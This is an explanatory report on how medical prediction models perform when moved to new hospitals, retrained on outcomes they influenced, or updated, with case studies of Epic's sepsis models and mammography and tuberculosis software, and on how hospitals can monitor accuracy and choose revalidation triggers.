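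Without correction, the Boston models had large gaps between patient groups even in Boston. For an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. X-ray models can infer a patient's age, sex and race from the image, and the models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps. Some corrections gave extra weight to groups on which the model performed poorly. Others penalised the model for encoding information that reveals the patient's group. Both kinds could close the gap in Boston with little or no loss in AUROC.

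Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high one at the other sites too, but this wasn't true of fairness. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was only weakly positive. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when fairness was measured across age groups, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung when it was measured across combinations of sex and race.

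In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there at almost the same rate, so it would have passed a subgroup test at Stanford. In Boston, the same model's error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Yang and colleagues found that a maker with only source data does better to choose the model that retains the least information about patients' groups than the one with the smallest fairness gap in those data. Models chosen this way had smaller gaps on average across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic. However, only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so the researchers could test fairness by race in just one new place. Equalising error rates also tended to make calibration less equal between groups, so a plan that sets a criterion for one may need a criterion for the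 other.

Other researchers have tried to change the training data instead. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used AI-generated images to add examples of underrepresented conditions and groups. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, from 2026, reports gains in both. A maker can try these methods when real images are scarce, but the resulting models still need testing on real patients at the destination, since the corrected Boston models also looked fair until Yang and colleagues tested them elsewhere.

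### When a model changes the outcomes it learns from

In the pneumonia example, the feedback loop ran through the labels that radiologists gave to scans. A loop can also form when doctors act on a prediction, because their actions may change the patient's outcome, and the next version of the model learns from that changed outcome.

A wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors believe the prediction and switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record now shows a death, and the next version of the model learns that patients like this one die.

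Adam and colleagues simulated how a model's false alarms can corrupt the data used to retrain it. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death before retraining. A model updated every year performed better than one frozen since 1997 when the records were accurate, but worse when they were altered.

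In another run, the researchers reset the alarm threshold after each update to keep the false-positive rate at 20%, as measured against the records. On clean test data, the actual false-positive rate kept climbing, while AUROC hardly moved. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the cutoff for predicting death moved steadily towards healthier people. These updates would therefore have passed acceptance criteria based on AUROC.

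The damage was smaller when the simulated doctors were more sceptical. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) later assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. Larger neural networks deteriorated more when the initial false-positive rate was high, because they were better at memorising the wrong outcomes. The paper also points out that a silent trial can't reveal the problem, because its predictions don't affect anyone's care.

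Correct predictions can also make the data used for retraining misleading. If a model warns that a patient is likely to die and treatment saves that patient, the record shows someone who looked very ill and survived. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this using data from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one test, they split a Boston dataset into ten periods. After each period, they changed a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals and retrained a mortality model.

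Even when only 5% of those deaths became survivals, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, which means 730 false alarms instead of 560 for every 1,000 patients who would survive. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% relative to its original value after one retraining.

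Those losses are very large for so few altered outcomes. Some of the loss may come from a separate assumption in the simulation, that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients the model correctly classified as low-risk. The simulation recorded those patients as deaths.

A model can also distort the data used to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a warning system for kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the simulated warnings prevented half of the kidney injuries that the system correctly predicted, 185 of the deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity dropped from 63% to 54%. A company that buys records from such a hospital could train its model on data affected by a warning system it doesn't know about.

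*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same difficulty mathematically. For example, suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 40% risk of death, and a warning leads doctors to give a treatment that halves it. A model retrained on these treated patients estimates their risk at 20%. If the hospital treats only patients whose estimated risk is above 30%, doctors stop treating patients with these symptoms, and their risk returns to 40%.

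The error is worse if the update goes to a hospital that never offered the treatment. The true risk there is 40% from the first day, but the new version predicts 20%. Patients in the two hospitals could match exactly in age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, so the summary statistics that the FDA asks for wouldn't reveal the difference. The maker would have to know how the source hospital responded to its alerts.

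### What real clinicians do with the alerts

The researchers chose how often doctors follow the model in all these simulations, and how often that changes the outcome. They also relied heavily on data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which supplied the Boston X-rays, the intensive-care records in both papers by Adam and colleagues, and part of Vaid and colleagues' data.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the guesswork with observations of CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. In the simulation that best matched what happened, about 10% of correct alerts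 prevented the bad outcome.

At that rate, each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger drop with half as many prevented outcomes, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the hospital, the model and the details of the simulation. But even the small losses here added up over successive updates, as in the earlier example of a maker that loses two points each time. One hundred alerts at one hospital are also too few to estimate precisely how often an alert changes an outcome, and the retraining was still simulated.

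The best remedy is unclear. Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and they think this may help. But it also removes many accurate records. Of 100 patients with alerts, perhaps 20 deteriorate, two avoid it because of the alert, and 78 were never going to deteriorate. Removing the last two groups discards 78 accurate records along with two misleading ones, and leaves only patients with alerts who deteriorated. The retrained model would then overstate the risk for similar patients unless someone recalibrated it. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, neither dropping patients whose care the model had changed nor marking them in the data restored the lost specificity.

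Even these partial remedies require a record of which patients' care the model changed. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking those patients. The researchers also advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before using a model there, according to ACP Internist. That would be a lot of work for a developer with hundreds of customers, but it could at least run the simulations for the hospitals that supply its training data.

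Another option is to keep the data from before the model went into use. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulations, false alarms grew most slowly when each update included the original training data. Retraining on the past year's data alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best way to adapt to a new records system.

That conflicts with the Toronto result, in which retraining on the most recent 60 days of data worked best. The dates may explain part of the difference. The Toronto data end in August 2020, two months before CHARTwatch went live at St. Michael's, one of the seven hospitals in the study. If St. Michael's used the 60-day method now, it would be retraining on patients whose outcomes the alerts had changed.

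## What happened when models were used in new places

Most of those experiments replayed old records. Outside researchers have also tested commercial models on patients at hospitals that use them. One of the most studied is a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and then offers them to its customers. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, with the weights kept small to avoid fitting the training data too closely. Every 15 minutes it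 gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis model at a hospital that was new to it, the University of Michigan's. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

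Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The company's statement, quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also presented the 183 patients as a benefit. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and it can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis.

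### Nine hospitals and a pandemic

Because one hospital could be an exception, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the same model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital. The AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.72, all below Epic's range.

The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. The two hospitals with the best results, both 0.72, had sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. But a higher sepsis rate didn't always mean a worse result. A hospital with a rate of 6.5% got 0.60, while one with 8.2% got 0.70, so a hospital couldn't have predicted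 its own result from its sepsis rate.

Covid-19 then changed the patients everywhere at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That helps explain why a larger share of patients triggered alerts, but having fewer healthy patients can't by itself raise the total number of alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some or all of the extra alerts may have been correct, but Michigan's nurses reported getting too many alerts and the hospital paused the system.

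### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version combines many small decision trees and uses a different definition of sepsis, the international consensus known as Sepsis-3. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

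The results for version 1 are therefore partly out of date. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 in live use across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
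|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold, which is good evidence that an update to a live model helped in several places.

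The study is weaker evidence about why version 2 performed better. All four health systems had first trained version 2 on their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs as shipped, or how much of the gain came from local data. The researchers also counted cases by Sepsis-3, the definition used to train version 2 but not version 1. And version 2's alerts may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

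The sites still differed after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected. Version 2 also has no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. Counting those patients as missed would have lowered the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

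In August 2025, three years after version 2 was released, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Rival explanations for the poor results

The change in patients may not fully explain Michigan's lower score of 0.63. Epic's tests and Michigan's differed in several other ways, some of them unrelated to the patients.

One difference was the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, partly combined with codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise. Cull and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 elsewhere using a definition based on diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

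Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, directly measured how the definition of sepsis affects the result. They ran a locally trained version 2 in silent mode at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States and judged the same scores from 198,494 encounters by three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 by the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and 0.85 by the one used for national surveillance. Changing the definition alone can therefore move the AUROC by 0.09. Michigan's result was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range, so the definition could plausibly account for much of that gap. The definition is a poor explanation for the spread of 0.18 that Lyons and colleagues found within a single study.

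The choice of patients matters even more. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and many were easy to recognise as low-risk, which raised the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospital stays, so comparing its 0.63 with the recent figures of around 0.9 overstates the improvement. The mix of patients probably also contributed to the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, since the median visit there lasted about five hours.

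Prediction models often rank patients less accurately in new places. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new data. After adjustment for differences in patient characteristics, it was 0.68, so about a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. A drop for this reason makes the model less useful to doctors at the new hospital, even though it doesn't mean that the model learned anything false.

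A more serious possibility is that version 1's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and when a patient is receiving antibiotics, a doctor is usually already worried. At Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the team suspected some of the model's input data encoded clinicians' judgments. Such a model is likely to perform poorly at new hospitals, because hospitals differ in how early they order tests and drugs.

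Version 2 seems better in this respect. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in AUROC for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but the Sepsis-3 AUROC dropped to 0.75 for those made before the first order for a lactate test.

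Epic's point about thresholds applies more strongly to other measures than to AUROC. Patel and colleagues compare two studies of an Epic model that predicts death within a year, both with the alert threshold set at 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the model caught 63% of deaths with a specificity of 70%. Among older adults in general, it caught 23% with a specificity of 98%. The same threshold can also perform differently on different equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each of three makes of machine cut the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third. In such cases a hospital may only need to change the threshold rather than retrain the model.

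A hospital's workflow can also determine whether the same model is useful. In a randomised study at MetroHealth, emergency clinicians and pharmacists received Epic's warnings. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. The Michigan researchers measured predictions, and their result doesn't contradict this one because a mediocre warning can help if it reaches someone with time to act on it.

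The nine-hospital study remains the best evidence that location itself affected performance, because one team tested the same model across a single network. But patients at the hospitals with the most severe illness may have been harder for any model to rank by risk.

### Other products away from home

Models don't always perform worse in new places. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. The average AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 Covid-19 patients, to 0.85. For the model that predicts death within a year, the pooled AUROC was 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

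*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It covers 171 studies of AI models that regulators had approved or hospitals had put into use. When patients came from the country or city where the model was built, the AI was right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3%. For patients from elsewhere, the AI was right in 74.1% of cases and clinicians in 76.3%.

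The drop of almost nine points could come from moving the models or from other differences between the two groups, which consist of different models, diseases and patients. Nobody followed a single product from its original setting to a new one. The clinicians' accuracy differed by only one point between the groups, which suggests that the cases were about equally hard and makes a real loss from moving more believable. The literature search ended in January 2024, so the review provides little evidence about the newest products.

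Chen and colleagues find the second result encouraging because, they argue, an AI that only matches clinicians is still valuable where specialists are scarce. But they infer the match from the lack of a statistically significant difference. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI was 5.5 points less accurate than clinicians, and this difference wasn't significant either, because only about eight of the studies came from those countries. An update with results like those would fail any reasonable non-inferiority test. The review found no studies from low-income countries.

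### Why validation is never finished

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from results like these that a test supports claims only about the place and time in which it was done, a view Youssef and colleagues share. They therefore think nobody can truthfully call a prediction model "validated".

Patients differ even between hospitals that apply the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of the patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Even measurements that look simple can differ. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. More careful measurement at a new hospital can even make a model less accurate, because the model was trained on less careful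 measurements.

A model's risk estimates can also become less accurate over time. When a study in Britain and Ireland began in 2001, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. As with the kidney-injury models, AUROC showed no steady decline.

A model that has worked in 50 hospitals might fail in the next, but Van Calster and colleagues don't argue that this possibility should rule out approval. They would find good results from dozens of varied sites reassuring, and they want researchers to report how much performance varies as well as the average. For example, a model of Covid-19 deaths had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new site's result should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87.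 The number of deaths at a new site could be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

A regulator could base its acceptance criterion on the lower end of the prediction interval, which would show how poorly the model might perform at a new hospital. The average would be much less useful for this. The maker would need results from many sites to calculate the interval, and the new hospital would have to resemble those sites. To measure the model's performance itself, a hospital needs data on at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome, according to a rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite.

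### Whether an update has caused the loss

Epic's original model, version 1, did badly in new hospitals, and version 2 improved on it, although people who distrust updates often use the case as support. Stricter rules that delayed version 2 would have kept hospitals on version 1 for longer. But the hospitals that tested version 2 had trained it on their own patients, so their results don't support an update trained only on patients from elsewhere.

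*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. The maker had changed the newer version's design and trained it on data from more breast centres and more makes of mammography machine. The AUROC for all cancers rose from 0.908 with the older version to 0.928 with the newer one.

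Despite that gain, scores rose for some women and fell for others. The table shows how many cancers did and did not receive the top score of 10. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a screening round found nothing.

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 737 | 200 |
| Top score from the old version | 642 | 90 |
| Top score from the new version | 689 | 89 |
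| Gained the top score | 58 | 23 |
| Lost the top score | 11 | 24 |

The update brought no gain for interval cancers, where AI could add most to what radiologists already find. Of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, 20 had been read as normal by both radiologists, so the old version might have given the only warning. Ten invasive cancers found at screening also lost the top score, and six of them were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 24% of all invasive cancers found at screening. Ten cases are too few to show a pattern, but a maker could look for one in a larger set. The new version also gave the top score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy, up from 774 with the old version.

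The researchers applied both versions to old images, so nobody was harmed. The study involved only one model of mammography machine, so it can't show whether the update helped some makes more than others. The update would have passed an acceptance test based on overall sensitivity, and probably should have, since 81 cancers gained the top score and 35 lost it.

The clearest example of a loss from an update involves software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* reports that a newer version ranked patients better, mainly among older men who had already had the disease, but also gave higher scores overall. A clinic that installed it and kept its old threshold would have had significantly lower specificity and sent more people for further tests. Recent evaluations have found that updates to other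 tuberculosis software also shifted scores up or down. A clinic can prevent the loss by resetting its threshold if it knows that the scores have changed.

Updates to other software can do damage too. Halamka and Cerrato describe an unchanged Mayo Clinic algorithm that broke when a vendor's minor release changed the format of its results.

There is also evidence that some updates worked. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a program whose developer enlarged the training data and changed the design twice while radiologists were using it. In tests, accuracy rose slightly after one update and rose further after the next.

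None of these studies documents a retrained update that harmed patients, or one that made a live model less accurate at some hospitals while improving it at others. That is somewhat reassuring, but few people have looked for such cases. Larsen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that compared successive versions of a mammography model. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version could compare it fairly with the first only because they kept the first running on the same patients.

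## What monitoring can detect, and when it should trigger a new test

A hospital that installs an update and switches off the old version can no longer compare the two on the same patients. It can still watch for changes in the model's inputs, its outputs, and how often those outputs are right. Inputs and outputs are available the same day and cost almost nothing to record. Accuracy matters most to patients, but someone has to establish each patient's true condition to measure it.

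### Changed inputs

Staff can look for input drift by comparing recent patients with a reference group, such as the patients in the test that supported the last release. Rotalinti and colleagues list several statistics for this, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one input at a time. For age, staff calculate the share of each group under 20, under 21 and so on, and take the largest gap between the two groups. If the largest gap is at age 50, with 40% of the reference patients and 30% of the recent ones below it, the result is 0.10. With n patients in each group, chance alone produces a result above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) about 5% of the time.

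With 1,000 patients in each group, that cutoff is 0.06, so the test reports drift. With 100 patients it is 0.19, and the test misses the same change. With 100,000 it is 0.006, so a large hospital network will get alarms about changes too small to affect anyone's care. A hospital that tests 50 unrelated inputs every month can expect two or three false alarms a month.

Real drift may be harmless too. If a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 90% of older ones, its accuracy stays at 90% whatever the mix of ages. Accuracy can even rise if the hospital starts to see more of the patients for whom the model works best.

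Harm can also occur when the recorded inputs haven't changed. Rotalinti and colleagues mention early Covid-19 diagnostic models that did not include vaccination as an input. After vaccination began, patients could arrive with the same ages, symptoms and laboratory results as before, but these no longer implied the same risk, and a test on the recorded inputs would have shown nothing unusual.

A more basic limitation of input monitoring is that it cannot detect a bad update, because changing the model does not change the patients and so causes no input drift.

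### Changed outputs

Outputs can change on the day of an update, and a control chart is a simple way to notice. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a hospital network that scans 1,000 patients a week, 2% of whom have the disease. Staff would build the chart like this:

1. They choose a measure, here the share of scans the model flags each week, and find its usual value during a period when they know the model worked. On average the model raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so it flags 11.6% of scans.
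2. They calculate the standard error, the typical size of chance variation from week to week: √(0.116 × 0.884 / 1,000) = 0.0101, or about 1 percentage point.
3. They draw limits three standard errors either side of the usual value, at 8.6% and 14.6%. In a week of 1,000 scans, that means 86 and 146 flagged scans.
4. They plot each new week. Weeks with 109, 124 and 118 flagged scans need no action. A week with 155 is above the upper limit, so someone investigates.

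If nothing has changed, a week will fall outside these limits by chance about once in seven years. Limits at two standard errors would give an earlier warning but a false alarm every 22 weeks or so. Rotalinti and colleagues also favour two thresholds, one for warning and one for action, but base them on clinical concern. A screening program might tolerate a fair number of extra false alarms that mainly take up staff time, while a triage system needs a much lower threshold because a small rise in missed cases could be dangerous.

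This chart works well for detecting a loss of specificity. If specificity falls from 90% to 86%, the model flags about 155 scans a week instead of 116, and the count will probably cross the limit in the first week. But an output chart like this one is close to useless for detecting missed cases of a rare disease. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the model still flags 110 scans a week. Even if the model stopped finding the disease, it would still flag 98 healthy patients a week, which is within the limits.

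The chart also needs a lot of patients to detect changes reliably. At a clinic with 50 scans a week, the upper limit would be about 25%, so the model could flag twice its usual share of patients without crossing that limit.

A model can start flagging different patients even if the total number it flags stays steady. In Larsen and colleagues' mammography study, the two versions of the model gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, but about a quarter of them were different cancers. Only a comparison of both versions on the same women could show this.

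### Changed accuracy

Staff can use the same kind of chart for sensitivity, with batches of confirmed cases in place of weeks. In a batch of 100, the model should find about 90, with a standard error of 3 points, so the lower limit is 81%. If true sensitivity falls to 80%, each batch has a 54% chance of falling below the limit, so two batches will usually be enough to detect the drop.

A clinic with 20 cases a year needs five years to fill one batch. Fifty such clinics together would fill ten batches a year, so a maker has good reason to pool their results. Pooling makes the chart fast enough to be useful for detecting a loss that affects every clinic, but poor at finding a loss at only a few. If an update lowered sensitivity to 60% at five of the clinics and left it at 90% at the other 45, the average would be 87%, and a batch would cross the limit only about once in four years.

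Measuring sensitivity also requires finding the cases the model missed. If 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model leaves 884 patients unflagged, and two of them have it. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, four of 886 unflagged patients have it. Doctors would have to establish the true diagnosis of about 4,000 randomly chosen unflagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Most hospitals will instead wait for missed cases to turn up in later records.

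### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Patient outcomes can arrive too late to evaluate a version of a model while it is still in use. Suppose a model predicts death within a year, and its maker releases a new version every three months. By the time the hospital knows the one-year outcomes of the first patients scored by one version, the maker has released three newer versions and is about to release a fourth. The hospital could look at deaths within 30 days to get an earlier signal, but an update can improve short-term predictions and make long-term ones worse. Rotalinti and colleagues consider reliable drift detection with few labels or delayed outcomes an unsolved research problem.

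Missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 200 patients have a disease and the model flags 160 of them. Every flagged patient gets a confirmatory test, but doctors eventually diagnose only 10 of the 40 whom the model missed. The model's recorded sensitivity is therefore 160 of 170, or 94%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. Suppose an update then lowers true sensitivity to 60%. The model now flags 120 patients and misses 80, of whom doctors diagnose 20. Recorded sensitivity is 120 of 140, or 86%, so a true loss of 20 points appears as a loss of about 8.

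When doctors act on a prediction, they may prevent the event it warned of, and the record then makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. Suppose a model issues alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents 10 of those events, 20% of the alerts appear correct. If staff get better at responding and prevent 20, the figure drops to 10%. If they begin to ignore the alerts, it rises toward 30%, and the model looks more accurate. A hospital that tracked this figure might therefore switch off the model when its alerts were helping more patients than before.

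Treatment also distorts a comparison between a live old version and a new version running silently beside it. Suppose the old version warns about a patient, staff treat her, and she recovers. In the data, the warning then looks like a false alarm, and the new version looks correct if it did not flag her. The comparison therefore favours a new version that misses the patients whom staff can help.

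Rotalinti and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts can change patients' condition, the tests doctors order and the link between findings and outcomes, all at once. Monitoring is easier for models that detect something already present, such as pneumonia on an X-ray, because later treatment doesn't change what the X-ray showed.

### What an average hides

Even when outcome data are complete and accurate, an update can improve the average while harming one group. Suppose an update has the following effect on 1,000 patients with a disease.

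| | Cases | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 720 (80%) | 792 (88%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 852 (85.2%) |

A chart of overall sensitivity would show a 5.2-point improvement, even though missed cases in the subgroup have doubled from 20 to 40.

The obvious remedy is to chart each subgroup separately, but this takes a very large number of patients. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many patients with the disease:

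n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes 196 patients with the disease. If 2% of the subgroup has the disease, finding that many cases takes 9,800 patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup is a tenth of the population, it takes 98,000 patients in all. A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would need 98 years. Fifty such clinics pooling their data would need about two years, during which a maker that updates quarterly would have replaced the model eight times.

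A large loss takes fewer patients to detect. If everyone agrees that the old sensitivity was 80%, about 35 cases from the subgroup give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Finding that many cases still takes 17,500 patients, or roughly four months of work for the fifty clinics together. Because a promise to "monitor subgroup performance" might otherwise mean very little, regulators could ask each maker to state the smallest loss its monitoring could detect in a named subgroup, and how long that would take.

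No hospital can do this for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and illness, so someone has to choose the groups that matter most. The choice is legal as well as clinical, because, as Rotalinti and colleagues note, a change with little effect on safety can still raise legal problems in Britain if it disadvantages a group protected by equality law.

### Choosing a trigger

A revalidation trigger is an event or measurement that requires someone to retest the model. A US manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan largely chooses its own triggers.

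| Trigger | Useful for | Main weakness | Who acts, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Slow decline that causes no alarm | Sudden changes between dates | The maker or hospital repeats the accuracy test |
| Volume of new data | Making sure the test has enough cases | Small sites take years to reach it | The maker tests the current version before it considers retraining |
| Input or output drift | Early warning without diagnoses | False alarms, and missed losses of sensitivity | The hospital or maker investigates the cause |
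| Loss of accuracy | Direct evidence of possible harm | Needs many confirmed cases, often late | The hospital limits use and the maker investigates |
| New site | Finding a mismatch before use | Reveals nothing about later changes | The hospital and maker run a silent trial |
| New equipment | A change with a known date and cause | The maker may not hear about it | The hospital checks the outputs and tells the maker |
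| New version | Comparing two versions on the same patients | Costly if updates are frequent | The maker tests before release, and the hospital compares versions and can ask for a rollback |

New sites, equipment and versions make the best triggers because the hospital knows about them in advance, without having to detect them, so it can arrange a test before relying on the results. For example, when the mammography software update tripled call-backs, a hospital that treated the machine's update as a trigger could have compared call-back rates in the first week, without knowing how the images had changed.

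Testing on a fixed schedule suits slow decline. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift might take five to ten years, while abrupt drift can appear within days or weeks. An annual test would therefore detect gradual drift in plenty of time, but it could miss abrupt drift for 11 months.

A trigger based on data volume avoids uninformative tests, but it favours busy hospitals. If the maker retests after every 200 confirmed cases at a site, a large hospital might reach that number in months, while a clinic with 20 cases a year would take a decade. If the maker pools cases across sites instead, the large hospitals will supply most of them and dominate the result.

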